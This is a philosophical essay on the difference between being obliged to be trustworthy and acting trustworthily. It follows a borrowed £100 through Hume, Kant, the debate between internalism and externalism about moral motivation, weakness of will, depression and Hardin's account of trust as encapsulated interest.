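# Being obliged to be trustworthy and acting trustworthily

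## What it means to owe trustworthiness and to show it

Trustworthiness is what makes trust in a person well placed. Moral philosophers wrote about promises, contracts and debts for centuries before they treated trust as a subject of its own. As late as 1986, Annette Baier reported in *Trust and Antitrust* that she had searched in vain for a general account of the morality of trust relationships. The literature has grown a great deal since then, and much of it concerns the gap between being obliged to be trustworthy and acting trustworthily, which appears in ordinary dealings.

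Suppose a person lends a friend £100, and the friend promises to repay it on the first of next month. Whether the friend ought to repay is a moral question, and the promise more or less settles it, since the friend took the money and nothing has happened since to release them. Whether the friend will repay is a question of prediction, and the promise is relevant to it only if something connects the promise to what the friend does on the first of the month. The answers can differ, because a friend may owe the money and keep it, or may insist on paying out of pride after the lender has forgiven the debt.

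David Hume used almost the same case in the eighteenth century, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Someone has lent him money for a few days, the term has run out, and the lender wants it back. Hume asks, "What reason or motive have I to restore the money?" He accepts that the borrower owes it and wants to know what in human nature moves anybody to repay it.

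### Reliance, trust and Kant's walk

An obligation is what a person morally ought to do, whether or not they want to do it or will do it. Motivation covers the psychological states that move a person to act, such as affection, fear, ambition or a sense of duty. In the example, the lender is the truster, the person who trusts, and the borrower is the trustee, the person who is trusted.

On Richard Holton's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, to rely on something is to plan on its happening and to work around the supposition that it will. A lender who is not certain of being repaid still relies on repayment by planning to pay the rent with the returned £100. Reliance need not be on a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly twenty degrees colder and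 on a chair not to give way.

Trust is narrower than reliance. It is reliance on a person, for a particular matter, that the person can betray and not merely disappoint. The usual example is Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk. Hicks's *Heine on Kant and Robespierre as terrorists* reproduces a passage in which the poet Heinrich Heine describes a routine so regular that Kant's neighbours in Königsberg could set their clocks to half-past four when he stepped out of his door. Baier points out that if Kant had slept in one day, neighbours who counted on his habits might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. He had made no commitment to them, and a good clock would have served their purposes as well.

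Relying on the same regular walk could be trust in other circumstances. If Kant had promised a housebound neighbour to pass her window at half-past four, so that she would know when to take her medicine, he would let her down by staying in bed. *The Metaphysics of Trust* offers a similar variation, in which the citizens who set their clocks by Kant's walks would have been trusting him if he and the citizens had been collaborating in a common task. Philosophers disagree about which extra element turns reliance into trust, but most accept that there is one.

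We can also rely on people we no longer trust. In Baier's example, somebody has poisoned food in a shop. Customers who have stopped trusting their fellow shoppers may still buy there, relying on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards. Similarly, a lender who takes the friend's watch as security can plan on getting £100 back, from the friend or from a pawnbroker, without trusting the friend.

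Trust is usually limited to particular things. The standard form is "A trusts B to do X". Someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after their daughter. Baier prefers "A trusts B with valued thing C", because the trustee often has some discretion, within limits, over how to look after the thing. In her example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. The lender likewise trusts the friend only to repay £100 on time, which could be sensible even if the friend is hopeless at keeping secrets.

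### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

Trust is an attitude of the truster, and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other, as when people trust swindlers or suspect honest people. The word "trustworthy" has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

Calling someone trustworthy sometimes conveys that they are bound to do what they are trusted to do. "You can trust her with the money, she's a solicitor" works partly in this way, because it points to what solicitors owe their clients. Sometimes it means that a person is disposed to do the thing, so that they will do it in the circumstances likely to arise. And sometimes it means that a person is disposed to do it for the right reason, as when someone refuses to call a borrower trustworthy who pays every debt on time but only from fear of gossip. A friend who borrows £100 with no intention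 of returning it is bound to repay it but has neither disposition. Owing trustworthiness requires only being bound, while showing it requires conduct that comes from a settled feature of the person rather than from luck.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the clear conditions for being trustworthy are competence and willingness to do what one is trusted to do, so an obligation alone does not make a person trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about whether the willingness must also come from a particular motive. Russell Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest ties it to the trustee's own interest in maintaining the relationship, while others require goodwill or moral commitment, and some require no special motive. Nancy Nyquist Potter distinguishes "specific" trustworthiness, which holds within particular relationships, from "full" trustworthiness, a character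 trait shown towards everyone. A friend who always repays one lender but cheats the rest has only the specific kind.

### Acting from duty and merely conforming to it

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the best-known statement of the idea of doing the right thing for the right reason. Kant distinguishes acting from duty, which is doing what is obligatory because it is obligatory, from acting merely in conformity with duty, which is doing the same thing for some other reason. His example is a merchant who charges everyone a fixed price, so that a child pays the same as anyone else. The merchant serves his customers honestly, but his own interest requires this where trade is brisk, so his honest prices are no evidence that he acts on principles of honesty.

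Acting from affection is not acting from duty either. Kant imagines a man who helps others because their happiness gives him pleasure, and holds that this conduct, however amiable, has no true moral worth. When grief has numbed the man's sympathy and he still helps because he ought to, his action has moral worth for the first time. In the loan example, three borrowers might all repay £100 on the first of the month, and nobody could tell from that day's payments that one paid because the lender's brother is his employer, another because she is fond of the lender, and the third because he promised.

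Someone who is honest from duty and someone who is honest from self-interest differ in what they would do if circumstances changed. Kant says that conformity to the moral law on any other ground is "contingent and precarious", since such a ground will now and then produce right actions but more often wrong ones. Similarly, he says it is generally prudent to avoid false promises, because losing one's reputation may do more harm than the lie avoids, but breaking this rule can sometimes be very advantageous, and then prudence gives no reason to be honest. Kant is right that honesty from self-interest depends on circumstances, but his claim that such motives more often lead to wrong actions is harder to accept. In a busy market like that of his own merchant, self-interest may keep prices honest every day for years.

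Hume's version of the loan removes some of those supports. He supposes that the loan was secret and that the lender, who wants to hide his wealth, needs the repayment to be secret too. The public then has no stake in what the borrower does, but Hume thinks no moralist would say that the duty ceases. Secrecy also removes most of the borrower's worry about reputation, so the obligation is as strong as before but much of what ordinarily helps people honour it is gone.

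Hume nonetheless doubts that duty could be the original motive for repaying a debt. He argues that an action gets its merit from the motive behind it, so regard for the action's merit cannot be what first gives it merit. Some other motive has to come earlier, and he cannot find a natural one for repaying debts. Self-interest fails because honesty would end wherever the interest ended. Concern for the public is too remote to move most people when they pay a creditor. Kindness towards the lender fails when the lender is an enemy, or a miser who can make no use of the money. He concludes that the sense of justice arises from education and human conventions. He still accepts that people can act from duty. He grants that, for a person with a civilised upbringing, regard for justice is a satisfactory answer to why they should repay, and that someone who feels no gratitude may still do grateful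 things out of a sense of duty.

### Four steps from duty to act

To repay a loan because they owe it, a person has to recognise the duty, be motivated by that recognition, have that motive prevail over competing ones, and then make the repayment. A failure at any of these steps can leave the loan unpaid.

| Step | How the loan fails there |
|---|---|
| Recognising the duty | The friend has come to believe that the £100 was a gift. |
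| Being moved by it | The friend admits the debt and does not care. |
| The motive prevailing | The friend wants to repay, but wants a weekend away more. |
| Carrying out the act | The friend sets out to pay, and the bank has frozen the account. |

People are sometimes at fault for failing to recognise a duty. Kant describes a human tendency to argue against strict duties, cast doubt on their validity and, where possible, make them fit our wishes. A borrower who starts to recall that the lender "never really expected it back" is doing this. Moral philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely recognise a duty and remain wholly unmoved by it, so the friend in the second row may be more complicated than the table suggests.

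The friend who prefers the weekend away is the most familiar of the four. Kant reports the complaint that human nature is noble enough to adopt the moral law but too weak to follow it, and elsewhere he calls the inability to hold to good principles once adopted "fragility". His remarks on a man with gout suggest one way this happens. The man eats what tastes good and accepts the pain, because a single definite pleasure, available now, can outweigh a wavering idea of future well-being. Kant is writing there about happiness, not duty, but a present pleasure can outweigh a debt due in three weeks in the same way.

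Hume observes that if we learn someone had a strong good motive but circumstances unknown to us kept them from acting on it, we withdraw our blame and esteem them as if they had acted. We can judge a borrower this way even though the lender is still £100 short. But it matters that the obstacle was unforeseen. Kant describes a man in distress who borrows money on a firm promise to repay, knowing that he will not be able to. He too lacks the means when the day comes, but he did wrong by making the promise.

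These four steps describe how a duty leads to an act, but the same act can come about in other ways. The merchant charges honest prices whether or not he feels obliged to, and a borrower who set up an automatic payment months ago may repay without thinking about the debt. So a truster who asks only whether the money will arrive can sometimes ignore the four steps. They matter when only a sense of duty is likely to make the borrower pay.

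### What the truster can and cannot see

A lender who wants to know what sort of borrower they have faces a further problem, because they cannot observe a disposition directly. Hume writes that we have to look within a person to find the moral quality of what they do, but cannot do so directly, and so treat actions as external signs of motives. Kant goes further. He holds that moral worth depends on inner principles that nobody sees, and that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out hidden self-love as the real cause of a good deed. On this view, the friend may not know why they repay their debts.

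Past conduct is still evidence, but mainly of how someone will act in similar circumstances. Suppose the friend has repaid ten earlier loans, all within a circle of acquaintances who would have heard about a default. This record is a reason to expect the friend to repay an eleventh loan in the same circle. It is much weaker evidence that the friend would repay a secret loan, since either fear of gossip or a sense of duty would have produced the same ten payments. Honest people can also have trouble showing that they are trustworthy, because a newcomer to town has no record to point to and a swindler can make the same promise in the same tone of voice.

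For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, where the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. The lender may have good reason to trust the friend and still lose the money.

### Two kinds of expectation

"I expect you to pay me back," said to a friend, can express a predictive expectation that the friend will pay or a normative expectation that they should, because they owe it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 157*, the philosopher Martin Hollis drew this contrast, using the sunrise, an old alarm clock and a person of fixed habits as examples of the predictive kind and the lending of a book as an example of the normative kind. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the same contrast to trust,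 holding that the truster expects people to act as they should, and not simply as the truster assumes they will.

Each kind of expectation can occur without the other. Kant's neighbours had a predictive expectation of his walk but no normative one. Likewise, in an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else comes to count on the leftovers. The reverse happens when a person lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender is entitled to the money and would have cause for complaint if it did not come, but would be unwise to count on it.

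Owing trustworthiness and showing it usually go together, and the lender who trusts the friend believes both that the friend owes the money and that the friend will pay. The lender can infer the second from the first only to the extent that recognising a duty tends to motivate people strongly enough to act on it.

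## Whether recognising a duty moves a person to do it

The moral philosopher W. D. Falk observed in a 1945 article, quoted in Mahon's *Emotivism and Internalism* (2005), that when we try to convince people they ought to pay their bills, we expect success to make them at least slightly more inclined to pay. Falk thought it would be odd to hear someone reply that they now knew why they ought to pay but were "still without any incentive for doing so". On his view, people who accept the argument have some change of heart, though they may go on behaving as before.

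Falk was arguing against H. A. Prichard, W. D. Ross and C. D. Broad. As he read them, an obligation is a demand that confronts a person from outside, whatever that person happens to want. Broad (1946), in *Some of the Main Problems of Ethics*, does separate obligation from what a person wants. He sorts moral phenomena into judgement, emotion and volition, and his opening example is someone who believes they ought to keep a promise that might be more convenient to break. Falk objected that, if obligations were purely external, convincing someone of a duty would only inform them of a fact and need not bring them any closer to acting on it. He returned to the subject in an April 1948 address, *'Ought' and Motivation*. According to *The Rediscovery of Metanormativity* (2019), that address marks a turning point in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes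 them true.

Falk himself proposed that being obliged is a state of the person. To be obliged to do something is to be prompted by the thought of an action that would, on full and honest reflection, prove "unalterably more impelling" than any alternative. This secures the link between duty and motive, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. A borrower who reflected fully and honestly, and still found keeping the £100 more impelling, would owe nothing.

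William Frankena introduced the current terms for the dispute in a 1958 essay, *Obligation and Motivation in Recent Moral Philosophy*. He used "internalism" for the view that nobody can have an obligation, or see that they have one, without some motivation to fulfil it. The motivation may be dispositional, meaning it would show itself in suitable conditions. Externalists deny the internalist view.

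### Having a duty and believing that one has it

Frankena's definition covers both having an obligation and recognising that one has it, and these need separate treatment. Copp (1995), in *Moral Obligation and Moral Motivation*, finds three kinds of internalism in Frankena's essay. Setting aside the allowance for dispositional motives, they imply the following about the friend who borrowed £100.

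| View | What is necessarily true of the friend |
|---|---|
| Agent internalism | If she owes the money, she has some motive to repay it. |
| Belief internalism | If she believes that she owes the money, she has some motive to repay it. |
| Hybrid internalism | If she believes, truly, that she owes the money, she has some motive to repay it. |
| Externalism | None of these. She could owe the money, know it, and have no motive to repay. |

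Agent internalism, the view that anyone who has a duty has some motive to do it, is hard to defend. A friend who sincerely remembers a loan as a gift still owes the money but has no wish to return it. An agent internalist can reply that she has a dispositional motive, since she would want to repay if her memory were corrected. But suppose she remembers the loan and does not care. The agent internalist then has to say that she has a hidden motive or that she owes nothing, and if she owes nothing, people can escape their debts by ceasing to care about them. Copp points out that a moral obligation keeps its practical relevance for someone who says "I am not at all motivated by that sort of thing", and he counts this against internalism.

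Belief internalism does not have this consequence, because it concerns only the minds of people who accept that they have a duty. Most of the later debate is about some version of it, and from here on "internalism" means belief internalism unless stated otherwise. In *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, Swartzer formulates the connection between judgement and motivation as a necessary one. The unqualified thesis is therefore false if it is possible for someone to judge an act obligatory and feel no motivation at all, however rare such people are.

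### Hume and Kant on reason and motive

Hume's puzzle about what moves a borrower to repay is part of a general theory of motivation, which he sets out in the second book of the *Treatise*. He argues that reason only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers matters of fact, especially causes and effects. Neither activity moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with somebody because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt, and without that purpose the arithmetic would not move him. Learning that fire burns likewise affects what people do only because they already dislike pain. Since reason produces no impulse of its own, it cannot oppose one either, and Hume concludes that it is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

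In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone, because moral opinions influence what people do and reason alone does not. For example, people sometimes refrain from an act because they think it unjust. An externalist can accept everything Hume says about reason but take the premise about moral opinions as a weaker claim. On this reading, moral beliefs influence people because most people also want to be decent, and someone without that desire could hold the same beliefs and not act on them.

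Modern Humeans hold that motivation always requires a desire as well as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), their most sophisticated argument starts from direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it. A desire is a state in which we try to make the world match it, so not yet having what we want is no reason to stop wanting it. A single mental state that was both a belief and a motive would seem to need both directions of fit at once. The anti-Humean Margaret Little replies that one mental state could have both directions towards different things, so that a virtuous person believes that a state of affairs ought to be promoted and desires that it come about.

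Humeans also argue from cases, such as one in which two people believe that contributing to famine relief is a duty but only one of them writes a cheque. Russ Shafer-Landau, an anti-Humean, answers that the two may differ in some other belief, or that the one who does not give may have a competing motive that overrides the one her belief produces. He adds that people who have resisted a strong temptation usually say they did so because it was right, and do not mention a desire. Humeans distrust such reports, and Kant, who was not a Humean, also doubted that people can be sure of their own motives.

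Kant rejects the idea that every motive starts from a desire. *Kant's Theory of Moral Motivation* (1982) traces his quarrel with rival theories to this point, because if all action were based on desires, nobody could act from purely rational motives, and for Kant there would be no genuinely moral action. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he argues that pure reason can be practical, meaning that it can determine the will without help from inclination. He imagines a prince who orders a man, on pain of immediate execution, to give false testimony against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but he must admit that he could. He judges that he can because he is aware that he ought to. Kant allows that the moral law affects us through a feeling, respect, but he holds that reason itself produces this feeling.

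The example works well against Hume because a man who refuses to lie at the cost of his life does not seem to be serving some other desire. A Humean will still say that he must have cared about honesty or the accused more than about living. Either way, Kant concludes only that the man can refuse to lie, which is little comfort to the accused, whose life depends on whether he will. Kant thinks the moral law takes the form of an "ought" for human beings because we do not always follow it, whereas a perfectly rational will would do the right thing without being commanded.

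### Williams and reasons a person could act on

Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) extends Hume's argument to reasons. On Williams's account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could motivate them to do it. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as desires in the narrow sense, and deliberation includes using the imagination. A borrower who values the lender's good opinion, but has not noticed that she would lose it by defaulting, has a reason to repay even though she feels no urge to.

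Williams argues that if a person has a reason to do something, they must be able to act for that reason, and the reason must then be able to explain the action. Nothing can explain an action unless it connects with some motive of the person who acts. Williams uses the example of Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, in which Owen's family urges him to join the army because of the family's military tradition, but he hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, if Owen could not reach the decision to enlist by deliberating soundly from his own motives, he has no reason to enlist, even if his family wishes he had one.

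Williams's account of reasons leads to agent internalism about duty only if every obligation gives the person under it a reason to act. Someone who accepts both claims has to say that a borrower whom no motive could lead to repay has no obligation to do so. The alternative is to accept that a person can have an obligation without having a reason to fulfil it. In a later essay, Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to change. Williams says we can call this man ungrateful, selfish or brutal, but are wrong to insist that he has a reason to treat her better. Similarly, a lender could truly call an indifferent borrower dishonest. Williams also thinks that blame can sometimes supply the missing reason, because many people want the respect of those they respect, and blame can appeal to that desire.

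Even if Williams is right, a truster learns rather little from knowing that someone has a reason to be trustworthy. Having that reason means the person could reason from their present motives to acting trustworthily, but they may never do so.

### Michael Smith's defence of internalism

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains the most discussed modern defence of internalism. Strandberg's *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (2024) sets out the problem in Smith's title as three claims that are each plausible but seem incompatible: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgements motivate, and beliefs cannot motivate by themselves. Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, whereas Smith tries to keep all three claims by weakening the connection between moral judgement and motivation.

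Smith's version is the "practicality requirement". On this view, a person who judges that it is right to do something in certain circumstances is either motivated to do it in those circumstances or practically irrational, meaning that something such as weakness of will is distorting their motivation. The friend who admits the debt and feels no pull to repay is therefore possible, but she is practically irrational. Smith defends the requirement with an argument about what happens when good people change their minds.

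1. When a good and strong-willed person changes their moral judgement, their motivation reliably changes to match. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jones believes that abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades her that it is permissible, we expect her to lose the inclination to protest.
2. Something must explain this pattern. Either it comes from the nature of moral judgement, or it comes from some further motive that good people have.
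3. The practicality requirement explains it from the nature of moral judgement. Strong-willed people do not suffer from the distortions that break the connection, so they come to want the very thing that they now judge right.
4. An externalist needs a further motive that would follow a person's moral judgement wherever it went. According to Smith, only a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, could do this.
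5. Someone with only this motive would care about honesty, or the welfare of family and friends, merely as a means of doing what is right. Good people care about such things for their own sake.
6. So externalists have a false picture of good people, and internalism gives the better explanation.

Smith calls caring only about rightness as such "a fetish or moral vice". Philosophers distinguish wanting to do what is right *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever fits that description, from wanting it *de re*, which means wanting to do the particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping this promise. Most people would rather have a friend visit them in hospital because she wants to see them than because it is her duty.

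Smith has a separate argument based on expectation. He says that moral requirements apply to people simply as rational beings, and that the concept of a moral requirement includes our expecting people to do what it requires. Their rationality must then be enough to justify the expectation, which it could be only if moral requirements were requirements of reason. Copp reports that Smith means "expect" in the predictive sense, which makes the argument much less convincing. A lender can predict that an unreliable relative will not repay without misunderstanding the concept of obligation. *Moral Requirements Are Still Not Rational Requirements* objects that one of the steps does not follow. The objection concerns people whose moral judgements are mistaken. A borrower who misreads an ambiguous message as cancelling the debt is wrong about what she owes, but there may be nothing wrong with her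 reasoning or motives.

Thirty years after the book, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still thinks that the three claims state the central problem of metaethics and that the solution is a form of moral rationalism. But he now regards the book's account of what makes something desirable as "a dead end". He also no longer thinks that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently must misunderstand their own concepts, since ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had supposed. This weakens any use of internalism to describe ordinary people, because if moral concepts vary, some of those who say "I know I ought to" may be using one that doesn't guarantee motivation.

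### The amoralist and the charge of fetishism

David Brink's objection to internalism, developed in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), relies on the amoralist, someone who recognises moral requirements but is wholly unmoved by them. According to Brink, we can take seriously the old question of why we should care about morality only if a person could know what morality requires and not care. Hume's sensible knave differs from the amoralist in that he may have a conscience he has learned to overrule.

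Internalists usually answer that the amoralist does not really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right and wrong, like an unrepentant criminal who tells a judge that what he did was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. Many cases fit this description. But a person can have views on hard moral questions that differ from everybody else's, argue for them well, and still be indifferent to them, and it is difficult to see whose opinions this person would be quoting. Smith replies by comparing the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a device to name colours correctly. We may doubt that this person has fully mastered colour words, and Smith thinks we may similarly doubt that the amoralist has mastered moral ones. The analogy gives internalists a possible reply, but it is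 likely to persuade only those who already think that mastering moral words requires motivation as mastering colour words requires sight.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's 1999 article *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* gives a more detailed case. Virginia tries to get Patrick to help victims of political persecution. Patrick agrees that he is morally obliged to help but says that he could not care less. Internalists can explain this by saying that Patrick has a motive too weak to show, while externalists can say that he has none. Svavarsdóttir argues, in Wallace's (2001) summary, that internalists rule out the externalist explanation in advance, and that anyone who excludes a hypothesis that is not obviously defective owes a justification. Saying that moral judgements necessarily motivate would only repeat the disputed claim. She does not claim that Patrick's behaviour settles the matter.

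Johnson (2001) replies that Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she goes on describing the cruelty and injustice that the victims suffer, as most of us would. Johnson argues that this is reasonable only if Virginia thinks moral considerations have motivating power of their own, and that on the externalist account it would be pointless. Svavarsdóttir (2001) doubts that people typically persist in this way, and suspects that many of us give up on many people like Patrick. Those who persist may hope that the details will stir some feeling in him, or may be reluctant to believe that somebody who bothers to make a moral judgement has no moral commitment at all. These explanations seem sufficient. A lender who says "but you promised" to a shrugging friend may only hope that the friend will be ashamed, and need not have a theory about the motivating power of promises.

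Externalists' main reply to the charge of fetishism is that a person who wants to do what is right can also care about other people directly, so the desire to be moral need not be a good person's only basic concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Copp suggests instead that people are disposed to start wanting whatever they come to believe is right, without any standing desire to do right as such. Svavarsdóttir accepts the desire to be moral and denies that it is objectionable. She thinks it includes a concern for what is honest, fair and kind, and helps to turn the judgement that one ought to do something into wanting to do it. Someone who first visits a sick neighbour out of a wish to do the right thing may come to care about the neighbour, and the visits then no longer depend on the original motive.

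Zhang (2021) argues that people are fetishists even if the *de dicto* desire to do right is only part of their motivation, while Bosco (2025) argues that in some scenarios it would be counterintuitive to call such people vicious or morally imperfect. Bosco's view seems stronger. Kant's grieving philanthropist, who keeps helping others after he has lost his sympathy for them, is hardly a fetishist. The same is true of a borrower who, after her lender dies, takes some trouble to find out which of two relatives she ought to pay. Until she finds out, she can only want to pay whichever of them is the right person. A desire to do right that still moves her when she lacks affection or information is valuable to anyone who depends on her.

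### Depression and weakness of will

Amoralists may be rare, but nearly everyone has known someone too dispirited to do what they thought they should. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the standard philosophical treatment, Michael Stocker argues that tiredness, illness, apathy, despair or a sense of futility can lessen a person's desire for what is good without changing their opinion of how good it is. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite depressed people, along with psychopaths, as everyday counterexamples to internalism. A depressed borrower may know what she owes, to whom and why it matters, and still feel no motivation to repay it.

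This case is inconsistent with the unqualified thesis that moral judgement always brings some motivation, unless the borrower has a motive that neither she nor anyone else can detect. It is consistent with externalism and with Smith's practicality requirement, since Smith counts depression among the conditions that can stop a moral judgement from motivating. But the case does not clearly favour externalism, because depression also weakens motives unrelated to morality. A depressed person may stop eating properly or answering messages from people she loves, and people do not conclude from this that she no longer values food or friends.

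Some depressed people may also have the motive that philosophers say they lack. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a writer recalls lying paralysed in bed, desperately wanting to get up but feeling as unable to do it as if "handcuffed to the posts". The writer is baffled that some philosophical work on depression assumes that severely depressed people want nothing. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, likewise confines the problem of missing desires to "affectless" depression, in which a person has no affective experiences. The blog's writer is a better example of a motive that fails to produce an act than of a judgement that fails to produce a motive. A lender would go unpaid in either case, but the distinction affects what would help. A reminder of the debt would tell such a person nothing new, whereas a friend who sat beside them and made the payment might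 solve the problem.

Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. In its ordinary form it is compatible with internalism. The friend who spends the £100 on a weekend away, and feels bad about the loan throughout, has a motive to repay but a stronger motive to go. Only very strong versions of internalism rule out such a case. Hare wrote that we cannot sincerely assent to a command addressed to ourselves and yet not perform it, if the time has come and we are physically and psychologically able to. On that view, the friend either could not have repaid or did not sincerely accept that she should.

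Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) explains why it can look paradoxical to say that someone freely acts against her better judgement. It is plausible that people who freely do one of two things do the one they want more, and that they want more to do whatever they judge better. Together these claims imply that nobody freely acts against their better judgement, yet people seem to do it constantly. Davidson's solution is that a weak-willed person who fails to repay a debt judges repaying better in the light of all her reasons, but does not draw the further, unconditional conclusion that repaying is better. Many philosophers find it simpler to reject the claim that people most want whatever they judge best, because the strength of a desire can vary separately from a judgement about what is better.

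People can lapse without acting against their judgement at the time. Richard Holton has argued that weakness of will is better understood as giving up a resolution too readily. The friend may resolve on payday to set the money aside, and by the weekend have talked herself into thinking that the lender can wait. When she spends the money, she thinks it acceptable to do so. Her motives have followed her judgement, as internalists would predict, but the lender still goes unpaid.

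Weak will also raises a difficulty for the practicality requirement. Copp imagines a character called Alice, whom Smith would classify as weak-willed and therefore irrational. Copp argues that she may be rational in every respect. He also argues that if lacking the motive is enough by itself to make a person irrational, the requirement becomes the tautology that people who judge an act right are motivated to do it unless they are not. To avoid this, Smith needs an independent account of irrationality and a reason to think that everyone unmoved by duty is irrational in that sense.

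Wallace proposes that people are irrational when they are not motivated by their own judgements about what they have reason to do. Someone in mid-career who does not accept that they have reason to save for retirement is imprudent but not irrational, while someone who accepts it and feels no motivation to save is irrational. Similarly, Patrick might agree that his duty to help the persecuted counts strongly in favour of helping and still be unmoved, perhaps because he is depressed. Or he might accept that he has a duty but deny that duties count in favour of doing anything. Wallace thinks the second Patrick is closer to Svavarsdóttir's description and has made no simple conceptual mistake, because the concept of morality does not include the idea that moral considerations are genuine reasons. Wallace does believe that they are genuine reasons, so he thinks correct deliberation would motivate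 Patrick. This claim is about how Patrick ought to think, so it cannot be used to predict that he will help.

### What a lender can infer from a sincere admission

If one version of internalism were true, it would be quite safe to trust anyone who recognised their duty. J. L. Mackie attributed this version to Plato, for whom knowledge of the Good overrides every contrary inclination. Mackie, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, inferred that Plato's philosopher-kings can "be trusted with unchecked power" because their education has given them this knowledge. If ordinary people were like this, anyone who sincerely said "I know I owe you £100" could be relied on to pay. Contemporary philosophers reject a connection this strong, and they generally take no position on how strong moral motivation is.

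The most defensible internalism therefore gives a lender information about only one of the four steps from duty to act. A friend who sincerely recognises the debt will have some motivation to repay it, unless depression, weakness of will or some other irrationality interferes. That motivation need not be noticeable. Internalists who say that Patrick must feel some tendency to help, however minute, must accept that a borrower could have an equally minute tendency to repay and still keep the money for years.

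Internalism also doesn't assure the lender that the friend will recognise the debt, and it may even be a reason to worry that the friend won't. If admitting a debt brings an unwelcome pull to pay it, a person who wants to keep the money has a reason to decide that it was a gift. This fits Kant's remark that we tend to argue ourselves out of strict duties. A friend who disputes the loan may be more sensitive to duty than one who cheerfully admits it and does nothing.

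Internalists and externalists would make much the same forecasts. Svavarsdóttir says that no externalist would deny that the connection between moral judgement and motivation is pervasive, and internalists accept that it can fail. Internalists would explain an indifferent borrower as insincere or irrational, while externalists would say she lacks a desire that most people have. On either view, a lender who knows only that the friend admits the debt does not know how much she cares about paying it. A mild concern for honesty might be enough for her to repay £100 in an ordinary month, but not £10,000 when she is about to lose her house.

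## Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on what the trustee stands to lose. A lender may find it easier to tell what a friend would lose by not repaying £100 than how much she cares about paying her debts. If she would lose a friendship she values, the lender has a reason to expect the money back, even if her sense of duty is too weak to make her pay.

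Hardin develops his account of trust as "encapsulated interest" in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from the book's first page. By that definition, to trust someone is to think they have an interest in giving weight to your interests in a particular matter because they value "the continuation of our relationship". For example, a friend who has borrowed money wants to stay friends with the lender. She can do that only if she treats the lender decently, so the lender's interest in getting the money back becomes one of her own.

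Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, describes the relationship as ongoing, with two people doing things for each other. He adds that a truster need only believe that the trustee has a strong interest in not letting them down, not that the trustee never will. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, mentions that one person's interests can also become part of another's when the trustee identifies so closely with the truster that the truster's welfare matters to them directly, as a child's does to its mother. In many cases, though, the trustee wants the relationship to last.

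Interests that merely coincide differ from encapsulated interests. Drivers in North America keep to the right, and Hardin notes that the convention sustains itself because each driver has an interest in following it. Drivers can rely on oncoming drivers to keep to their side, but those drivers are avoiding a crash and would do the same if they cared nothing about the people in the other cars. Similarly, Faulkner (2017) reports in *The Problem of Trust* that, for Hardin, Kant's neighbours could have trusted him to walk past only if he had "their interests at heart" in deciding to go.

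The trustee need not be fond of the truster. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, imagines oligarchs who despise one another but agree to fix prices. The first to raise prices has to trust the others to follow and not undercut the new price. On Hardin's account, the first mover has reason to expect this because they all want the arrangement to continue, and it will collapse if the first mover loses money.

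### Why theories of trust are often theories of trustworthiness

For Hardin, "I trust you" means "I believe you are trustworthy". If so, there is not much to explain about trust itself beyond how people form such beliefs and whether their evidence is good. The harder question is what makes people trustworthy. Hardin complains that most rival theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness. For example, a philosopher who says that trust rests on the other person's moral commitments is describing what makes that person trustworthy.

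Cook calls the failure to distinguish trust from trustworthiness perhaps the most common flaw in the literature, and suggests that much public worry about declining trust is really about a lack of trustworthiness. If a bank has been cheating its customers, persuading them to trust it again would only make them easier to cheat. It would be better to make the bank honest and let customers see the change for themselves.

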